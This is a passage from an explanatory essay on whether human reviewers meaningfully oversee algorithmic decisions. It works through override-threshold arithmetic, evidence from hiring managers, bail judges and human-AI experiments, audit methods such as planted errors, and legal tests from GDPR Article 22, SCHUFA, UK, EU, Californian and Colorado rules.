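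### Liability can push a clinician either way

A doctor who disagrees with software also has to think about lawsuits. If she dismisses a correct warning, the patient's lawyer can show a jury that the computer found the disease and she ignored it. If she follows wrong advice, the lawyer can ask why she didn't use her own judgement.

The override threshold can include both kinds of blame. Let B be the penalty she expects for overriding a right recommendation and C the penalty for accepting a wrong one. She now avoids C as well as gaining G when she corrects an error, and risks B as well as L when she overrides a correct answer, so the threshold becomes

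(L + B + k) / (G + C + L + B).

With the values from the missed bleed (G = 9, L = 1) and no other burden on the doctor, the results are:

| Penalties the doctor expects | Override threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 10 for a mistaken override only | 55% |
| 10 for a mistaken acceptance only | 5% |
| 10 for either mistake | 37% |

Most surprisingly, the last row shows that if a court punished both mistakes equally, the doctor would override much less often than is good for her patients, even though equal penalties would seem fair to her. As the equal penalties grow, the threshold approaches 50%, and she chooses whichever answer seems more likely to be right. Her patients need her to act on much weaker suspicions, because a missed bleed does more harm than a false alarm.

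In practice, the penalties a doctor faces probably depend more on the patient's outcome than on whether she agreed with the software. A patient with an undetected bleed has much more reason to sue than one who had an unnecessary second scan. Fear of a lawsuit therefore encourages the doctor to override the software when it reports no bleed and to accept its finding when it reports one. This makes her more likely to report disease, and patients may get more tests than they need.

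### Who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, argues that blame tends to fall on the human nearest to a failure, whom she calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense. The organisation automates most of a task but keeps someone formally in charge who has little control over how the system behaves. When the system fails, that person is the last one who could have prevented the harm, so people focus on what they did in the final seconds.

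The EDPS quotes Elish on an Air France crash in which the crew had to take over in an emergency. Elish writes that people do badly at this, and research shows that a sudden handover makes their performance worse. Wagner has a similar concern about reviewers who carry legal liability without real control.

The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in March 2018 is a harder case for this argument. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching television on her phone, which impaired her ability to act in time. She was plainly at fault, but the American transport safety board also found that Uber's system had not done enough to make sure she watched the road. Punishing her might make other drivers more careful, but the next driver would still have the same monotonous job and lack of safeguards.

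Reviewers who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to look properly, because a person who can approve everything without consequence will be tempted to do so. But the Uber driver was already responsible for the car, and she still did not keep her eyes on the road. At naviHealth, a training document told managers to log and audit every conversation that coordinators had with patients and nursing homes. This made the coordinators thoroughly accountable, and they said it pushed them towards the algorithm. These cases can't show how careful the same people would have been with less responsibility, but they and the quality scores of content moderators suggest that accountability makes people attend to whatever their employer checks.

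It matters whether an employer judges an override by its outcome or by the reviewer's reasoning. Suppose a doctor overrides a "no bleed" result whenever she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is wrong. If a correct override benefits the patient by G = 9 and a mistaken one harms the patient by L = 1, each override is worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 on average, so she is right to do it. But if her estimates are accurate, about four in five of her overrides will be false alarms. A manager who only counted mistakes would conclude that she should trust the software more. The manager could distinguish her from a colleague who was guessing by asking what she had seen on the scan.

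An employer can also look for causes of failure beyond the reviewer. The law firm DLA Piper says that an EDPS checklist for human oversight covers whether operators have the authority to override, suspend or disregard automated outputs, and whether the organisation analyses the root causes of failures. Such an analysis might show that a reviewer was careless, or that her manager had told her not to change anything.

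### Written reasons

Employers have good grounds to ask for written reasons when a reviewer overrides a recommendation. Developers can use the reasons to find where the software fails, and the person affected can challenge them. Asking for reasons may also deter favouritism, such as the preference for applicants of one's own nationality in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues. An extra step does not always stop reviewers from disagreeing. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County still dropped about a third of the cases marked as mandatory, although they needed a supervisor's approval each time. They might have dropped more without the rule, and some of those decisions might have been mistakes.

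The objection is that only reviewers who disagree have to write down their reasons. If the employer also requires reasons for agreement, and giving them adds a burden a, the threshold becomes (L + k − a)/(G + L). In the missed-bleed example, a burden of 4 on overrides alone raised the threshold to 50%. If agreeing carries the same burden, the two cancel out and the threshold returns to 10%.

Requiring reasons for every decision, not only for overrides, is fairer but takes much more time. Suppose a moderator decides 400 cases a day, overrides 20 of them and needs a minute to write each reason. She would spend 20 minutes explaining only the overrides, but almost seven hours explaining every decision. She would probably start pasting in the same sentence, and her employer couldn't tell from it whether she had looked at the case.

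A less time-consuming solution is to choose one case in ten at random, before she decides it, and require reasons whether she agrees or disagrees with the software. That takes 40 minutes a day, and disagreeing is never more work than agreeing. The employer would collect reasons for only about two overrides a day instead of 20, though that is still around 40 in a month of 20 working days. It could also invite her to add a note to any other case where she thinks the software has made an interesting mistake.

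The argument for requiring reasons every time is stronger when a single decision can do serious harm, and the requirement can depend on the decision's effect on the person. In its policy documents, UnitedHealth promises a written explanation when it refuses all or part of a request. Under a rule like that, a reviewer has to write an explanation when she accepts a recommended denial, but not when she overrides it and approves the care. This could tempt her to approve weak claims to avoid the paperwork, at a real cost to the insurer and the people who pay for coverage. But the rule at least puts the burden on the decision that could leave a patient without care.

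NaviHealth, by contrast, told coordinators in its training material how to respond if a nursing home argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to reply that the algorithm had already compared the patient with similar people across the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is reasonable to ask a nursing home, which earns money from every extra day. But a coordinator who already thought the patient was different had to ask it anyway, and then explain to her manager why the stay had run over.

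## Whether human overrides improve decisions, and how to tell

Giving reviewers time, information and authority improves decisions only if most of the recommendations they override are wrong. A naviHealth coordinator who was free to treat a patient as an exception could still have been wrong about that patient, and there is a good deal of evidence that people often override correct recommendations.

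### Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make their algorithms safe. To support his first premise, that policies do rely on it, he collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

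His second premise is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone to rubber-stamp them. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often detained people an algorithm had recommended releasing, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green expects "meaningful" oversight to do little better, because most officials in high-stakes settings can already override algorithms, explanations rarely help them find errors, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

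He concludes that these policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency unwilling to let an inaccurate algorithm decide alone can adopt it by promising that a person will check its decisions, and can then blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

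Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing, but it upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without the score. There is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and when it does change one, the defendant depends on the judge to notice if the score is wrong.

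Part of Green's argument doesn't depend on how well people review recommendations. He thinks some systems, such as police facial recognition, are unjust even when they are accurate, and that good oversight would only make them harder to oppose. Evidence about overrides can't settle which systems governments should have.

Green doesn't want algorithms to run alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and why this one is trustworthy. If people are to oversee it, the agency must show by experiment that they can, preferably by testing members of the public first and then the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan before the agency uses the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council before city departments can use surveillance technology.

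### The reply that reviewers lacked the means

Supporters of human review can answer that most of the notorious failures happened where nobody could have reviewed properly. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without opening the files, Robodebt staff had targets that rewarded volume, and some Polish managers prohibited overrides. These cases show that organisations can make review impossible, but they are little evidence of how well people review when they have what they need.

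This reply explains some failures better than others. The radiologists in the mammography experiment could see the whole image and enter any category they liked, and most still followed wrong suggestions. Supporters could also explain away every failure by finding a missing condition afterwards, so they need to say in advance which conditions they think are enough.

An employer could then test the claim by giving randomly chosen reviewers the full case file, time to read it and freedom to disagree without filling in a form. The other reviewers would work as before on the same cases, including some with recommendations known to be wrong. If the reply is right, the better-equipped reviewers should catch more errors without reversing many more correct recommendations, and their final decisions should be better than the system's own. If those decisions are no better, Green's second premise holds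 even under good conditions. Green calls the limits of improved oversight an open empirical question.

### Two measures of override quality

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Carla and Dev each review all 1,000 and override 50. Carla's overrides are right 40 times. She misses ten of the system's errors and adds ten of her own, so 20 final decisions are wrong. Dev's overrides are right five times. He misses 45 errors and adds 45, so 90 final decisions are wrong, compared with 50 if no one had reviewed the recommendations.

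The share of errors caught is the number of correct overrides divided by the number of wrong recommendations, and the share of overrides that are right is the number of correct overrides divided by the number of all overrides. The two shares are equal for Carla and Dev only because each made 50 overrides and there were 50 wrong recommendations.

| | Override rate | Errors caught | Overrides that are right | Errors left |
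|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | – | 50 |
| Carla | 5% | 80% | 80% | 20 |
| Dev | 5% | 10% | 10% | 90 |
| Overrides one obvious error | 0.1% | 2% | 100% | 49 |
| Overrides everything | 100% | 100% | 5% | 950 |

An employer who looked only at the override rate could not tell Carla, who removes more than half of the errors, from Dev, who almost doubles them. Dev's overrides are right more often than the 5% expected from random overrides, so he has some idea of which recommendations are wrong, but not enough to be useful. An employer needs both shares because, as the last two rows show, a reviewer can score perfectly on one of them and still do almost no good or a great deal of damage.

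If there are only two possible answers and both kinds of error matter equally, overrides reduce the number of errors when more than half of them are right. If one kind matters more, the share that must be right is the override threshold for a reviewer with no personal burden. In the missed-bleed example (G = 9, L = 1), that threshold is 10%. With those values, Dev's 5 right overrides would gain 5 × 9 = 45 and his 45 wrong ones would lose 45 × 1 = 45, so his overrides would do no net harm, even though they leave many more errors.

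### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does. The results are in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A g of 0.5 is usually called a medium effect.

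On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One team of researchers found that giving people the final say can lower or raise accuracy compared with using the AI alone. They tested two tasks with the same experimental design and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People who identified birds in photographs were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

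Later systems have not removed the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain in experiments from 2022 and 2023, a possible sign of progress. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found much the same as before. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

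The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Without that test, an experiment can show that AI helps people, but a decision about human review depends on whether people with AI do better than the AI alone. Both analyses also include tasks such as writing, where people do more than accept or reject an answer. In the 2024 review, the losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options.

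*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and that they improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people did not improve on the questions the AI got wrong. Most recommendations at work are closer to the second case, since a risk score or ranking gives the reviewer an answer but no way to discuss it.

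The experiments may also be unfair to reviewers, because participants seldom had a chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Participants typically came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without being told the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

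This only weakly supports the view that reviewers fail because they lack the right conditions. None of the researchers randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the ten papers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback is also hard to provide in jobs such as recruiting, where the right answer is often never known.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Evidence from real workplaces is harder to collect, and some of it is less favourable to reviewers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Their 445 hiring managers saw the ratings but could still hire whom they wanted.

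For each applicant a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every higher-rated applicant who went unhired. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. For example, suppose a manager has six green applicants and four lower-rated yellow ones for three jobs, and hires two greens and one yellow. That makes four exceptions, because four greens went unhired while the yellow got a job. If she had hired three yellows, all six greens would have been passed over for each of them, making 18 exceptions. Her rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%, which is also the average rate in the study.

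Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays 6% to 7% shorter. Early departures mattered to the firms because half of the workers left within 99 days and all of them spent their first weeks in paid training. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but only by about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

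A manager with many exceptions isn't necessarily a poor judge. Her best green applicants may have turned her down, and the researchers could not see job offers. But the results were similar in cases with enough green applicants to fill every job, where refusals were less likely to be the reason. The researchers also compared some applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired in a later month with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. If managers had usually seen something that the test missed, the applicants hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be chance.

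Data from the firms that measured output per hour showed no sign that managers had accepted less loyal workers to get faster ones. The study shows that these managers overruled the test more often than their knowledge justified, though it doesn't prove that every exception was a mistake.

### What set the better bail judges apart

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

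A judge may override because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, even if she agrees with it about who is most dangerous. To separate that preference from disagreement about risk, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct among those people with the misconduct they would expect among the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

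About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would have lowered that rate from 15.9% to 14.7%, although total misconduct would have risen because more people would have been free.

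The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The researchers could not reliably identify these judges individually, so they compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points on average, and the others lowered it by 1.5. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the difference was not just luck.

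The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the information it used. Experience, political party and legal training didn't predict which judges were better. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but the main difference was how judges used information the algorithm left out.

Each judge had a report on the defendant that included details such as the address, a description of the charges and any threat to others. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these were weak predictors of risk. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which predicted misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight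 to mental health, substance abuse and money. The better judges set cash bail less often and required treatment or supervision more often.

Weaker judges also reacted more to events unrelated to the defendant. After someone else was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

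These judges had full authority and a single, clear goal and still made decisions worse, which Green's supporters can fairly cite. But the judges had little time and little information of their own. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, the hearing lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who were much better at noticing wrong scores, had listened to the call and could open the family's records.

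But poor conditions can't explain the gap between the judges, because the better ones worked in the same court with the same kind of report. A longer hearing might have helped the weaker judges, or it might have given them more irrelevant details to act on. Reviewers need not only access to the facts but also knowledge of which ones matter. The court could perhaps have taught judges some of this by showing them the outcomes of their earlier cases.

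Public pressure can reduce overrides without clearly improving decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

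As systems improve, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct recommendations to spoil. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that she reverses. Her review removes ec errors and adds (1 − e)f, so it reduces the total when

c / f > (1 − e) / e.

For most of a reviewer's overrides to be of wrong recommendations, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one if 5% of recommendations are wrong. If 1% are wrong, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

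Carla corrects 80% of the wrong recommendations and reverses about 1% of the right ones, a ratio of 76. That made her very useful when 50 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong. Suppose a new version of the system makes only ten errors in 1,000, and Carla reviews its recommendations just as accurately as before. She corrects eight errors and adds about ten, which leaves about 12 where there would have been ten without her. Her employer would now have fewer errors if it stopped asking her to review every case.

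A reviewer who is told that the system has improved might override it less often, but the remaining errors may be harder to find. When Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges with a more accurate algorithm, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

Review can still be useful after the system improves if missed errors do much more harm than false alarms. If each correction gains 9 (G) and each mistake loses 1 (L), Carla's eight corrections gain 72 and her ten or so mistakes lose about 10. Her employer could also ask her to review only the cases where she is likely to know something the system doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

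The system may also fail. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight: taking over when a system fails, catching its individual errors, and doing better together than either the human or the system could alone. They regard the last as the most demanding. A reviewer who adds two errors per 1,000 cases on ordinary days may be worth keeping for the day when the system starts getting half its cases wrong. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment did better than the failing AI would have done alone. But regularly checking the system's accuracy might catch the failure sooner, and would not add errors in the meantime.

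### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may also become less skilled as the system improves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their work, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the same thing is happening with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research that links long use of AI to lost skills, lower vigilance and less critical thinking. Software developers, for example, can know so little about the code an agent writes that they struggle to fix even simple faults. People who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skills needed to check its work.

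Their paper argues for better design but reports no measurements of its own, and it describes some of the evidence as early. Most experiments on people and AI are too short to show whether skills last. People probably lose skills they never use, but this evidence doesn't show how quickly that would happen to a radiologist or recruiter.

A reviewer who misses more errors after a year may have lost some of her skill or may be checking less carefully. Her employer can find out which by occasionally giving her cases without the system's output. If she is as accurate on them as she used to be, she still has the skill and probably trusts the system too much. If she is less accurate on them too, she needs practice. The unaided cases would provide some of that practice. The employer could use old cases whose answers it already knows, so that nobody's treatment or job depends on her decisions. Mitchell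 and colleagues also recommend moving staff between tasks and training them to recognise when they are tired.

### Planted errors

Carla's and Dev's scores are easy to calculate because we know which recommendations in the example were wrong. An employer has to find that out, and one way is to plant wrong recommendations in cases whose correct answers it already knows and count how many the reviewer corrects.

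*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which participants completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work had no defect in some tasks, an obvious defect in others, and an easily missed defect in the rest. The researchers separately measured how thorough and confident the participants felt, what they did to check the work, and whether they found and fixed the defect. Employers often have only the first two kinds of evidence, such as a staff survey or a log of which files people opened, and neither kind shows whether anyone caught a mistake.

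Planted errors should resemble the ones the system makes. If they are easier to spot, the reviewer's score will be too high. The employer also has to include correct recommendations on equally difficult cases, because otherwise a reviewer could get full marks by overriding anything that looked unusual.

Measuring one reviewer well takes many planted errors. If she catches 16 out of 20, the best estimate of her catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 58% and 92%. But if a hospital added 50 planted errors to the 50 wrong recommendations Carla usually sees, errors would become almost twice as common, and she might look harder than she normally does. It is more practical to plant a few at a time and combine the results for a whole team. The hospital must also make sure that a planted error never reaches a patient.

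### Blind second reviews

An employer can also have a second reviewer decide some of the same cases without seeing the recommendation, as in the moderation audits. This tests people on real cases and on the errors the system actually makes.

An employer needs to check the recommendations reviewers accepted as well as the ones they overrode. Checking only Carla's 50 overrides would show that 40 were right, but would miss the ten errors she accepted among the other 950 cases. A random sample of 100 of those 950 would contain about one error on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. The employer can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from the kinds of cases where the system often fails, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the total.

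Second reviewers make mistakes too. If one checked all 950 cases that Carla accepted and was wrong 3% of the time, he would wrongly object to about 28 of her 940 correct decisions, nearly three times as many as the 10 she got wrong. A third person or a panel should therefore settle the disagreements before anyone counts them as errors.

### Following what happens afterwards

Later events, such as a new employee leaving after a month, can sometimes show whether the reviewer or the automated recommendation was right, without anyone having to judge the case again. But decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can see. No one learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, or whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date.

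Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them commit misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, and nine of those 70 commit misconduct. The judge detained the other ten, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's total could be anything from nine to 19, so the judge's 12 could be better or worse.

Angelova and colleagues faced the same uncertainty on a larger scale. If anywhere from none to all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They narrowed this range by using the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges released nearly everyone with a risk score below a certain level, so the misconduct rate among those defendants was close to what it would have been if the whole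 group had been released. The researchers used the pattern across all the judges to estimate that rate. Their estimate depends on the pattern continuing beyond what they could observe, but they got similar answers with several other methods.

Hoffman and colleagues used a simpler way to learn about some of the applicants a firm had rejected. Their comparison group was applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired later. The weakness is that applicants who get a second chance may differ from those who don't.

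An employer could get better evidence by interviewing a few applicants chosen at random from those who narrowly missed being selected, since a mistake would waste only an hour. A hospital could not leave patients with suspected bleeds untreated to find out whether its doctors had been right to override the software, so it would have to rely on later scans, planted errors and second opinions.

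## Legal tests of whether a human really decided

Regulators and courts seldom have evidence from planted errors or blind second reviews, but they still have to determine whether a person or a program made a decision, because many legal duties depend on the answer. If an employer owes applicants an explanation and an appeal only when software decides alone, it can avoid both by paying someone to click "approve". The applicant is then worse off than with no reviewer, because the software still decides and she has lost the right to challenge it.

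Two imaginary hiring managers, Erik and Farah, illustrate the legal tests. Each has ten applicants and a program that scores and ranks them. Erik hires the top-ranked person without opening an application. Farah reads everyone's work samples, interviews all ten, looks at the scores and then decides. She chooses the top-ranked person too, so you can't tell from the result which manager reviewed the applicants.

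### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a job rejection usually does. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

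The word "solely" leaves a loophole, which European regulators tried to close in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. The guidelines require human oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Erik has the authority and may well be competent, but he considered only the ranking, so Article 22 applies to his decision. It doesn't apply to Farah's, although she must still follow the rest of the GDPR.

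The EU's Court of Justice addressed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank turned the person down after receiving this score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the customer a proper explanation, since the agency would not have decided anything and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

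By the same reasoning, a company that ranks applicants for Erik may itself be making an automated decision. The judgment concerned credit, but extending it to hiring is natural and resembles the argument about Workday's responsibility in the *Mobley* case.

The court did not define "strongly". The German judges who referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the applicant had a poor score. This is good evidence of influence if the banks looked at little else. But a careful lender with an accurate score would also refuse most people who scored badly, so the rate of agreement has the same weakness as the override rate. For Farah, a court would have to ask whether she would have chosen differently if she had seen another ranking, and she may not know that herself.

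The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a draft tool to help organisations design reviews that would count as meaningful. It is written for the "designers" who set up human intervention and the "assessors" who carry it out. Including designers is sensible because Erik probably didn't choose his screen or his workload. The authority stresses that the circumstances of each case are decisive and that the tool is not a checklist, so an employer that follows it still can't be sure it has done enough.

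### British law and guidance

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also allows such decisions more freely than EU law does, except when they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations making such decisions must tell people about them and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

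The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, asks whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. A person who simply applies the system's result is not meaningfully involved. Farah meets this test, but Erik does not. Requiring discretion as well as authority is useful because a manager may be formally allowed to change a ranking but under strict orders never to do so, as some Polish job-centre advisers were.

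When the ICO looked at automated recruitment, most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, mainly because they thought people were meaningfully involved. The evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. A regulator therefore can't rely on an employer's description of its process, even when the employer is being honest.

For better evidence, the ICO's audit guidance *Human review* recommends that organisations log when reviewers override a decision and what they considered, and test the process on a sample of decisions. It also suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, which is close to planting errors. An organisation can comply with the law without doing this, though.

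### The EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to an employer when a human really makes the decision. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes human oversight one of the duties of using a high-risk system. The European Commission's help desk for the Act gives a program that scores applicants' answers and ranks them as an example of such a system. The Act exempts some tools that do not materially influence decisions, but not tools that profile people, so Farah's interviews would not free her employer from these duties.

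Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their own possible tendency to rely too much on the system. This awareness may have little effect, since in the European hiring experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, a warning that the AI could lead to discrimination did not make people more selective about its advice.

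Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to take measures to follow the maker's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). Erik's employer could perhaps satisfy this with a one-day course and an override button. Neither article expressly requires Erik to examine an applicant before he accepts the ranking. Accepting it without doing so would be harder to defend if the maker's instructions required users to open every application.

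These duties were to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on whether a human decided.

### California's three-part definition

Businesses in California must comply with new rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules are part of the state's consumer privacy law, so they apply only to companies above a threshold such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal data of 100,000 people or households. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business makes a significant decision without human involvement.

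As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) summarises in *A view from DC*, human involvement requires the reviewer to understand the output and how to use it, analyse it alongside other relevant evidence, and have the authority to act on their own conclusions, even if that means changing the decision. An article published by Mondaq concludes that businesses can't avoid the rules by adding nominal human review.

Erik might meet the conditions on knowledge and authority, but he analysed no other information, so the rules apply to his employer. It would have to tell applicants beforehand how it uses the software, and give them access to information about the decision afterwards. Farah meets all three conditions, so her employer doesn't have to do either. The definition doesn't specify how much other information a reviewer must consider, so a manager who spent 20 seconds on each work sample could argue that she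 also met the conditions.

Businesses must normally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. But according to Zweifel-Keegan, an employer need not offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess how well people would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. One of Erik's applicants could then learn that software had rejected her and still have no right under these rules to ask a person to look again.

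### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has the most detailed rules on how a person reached a decision. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. The new law applies to employers of any size and, according to the National Law Review, covers employees and job applicants, whom the state's general privacy law mostly leaves out. An employer has duties under the act if software "materially influences" an important decision about a person, which means the output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it.

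It is hard to prove what influenced someone's decision, so the state's attorney general has written rules for inferring it. He published a draft in August, revised it in October and adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The rules presume that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

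The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

- They independently reviewed or analysed "substantial information" other than the software's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to carry out their own review.
- They had enough expertise in the subject.
- The employer has made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

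The rules include an example much like Farah's case. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because she saw the scores while deciding, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. If she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, as Erik did, she can't rebut it. Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which advises that saying a human made the final call "is not, by itself, a rebuttal".

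Farah's position therefore depends on her records as well as her work. If she kept her interview notes and her comments on the samples, her employer can probably show that the score did not materially influence her. If she threw them away, the law may treat her like Erik. She could also avoid the presumption by deciding before she looked at the scores. That would at least ensure she formed her own view, although experiments in which people answered before seeing a recommendation had mixed results.

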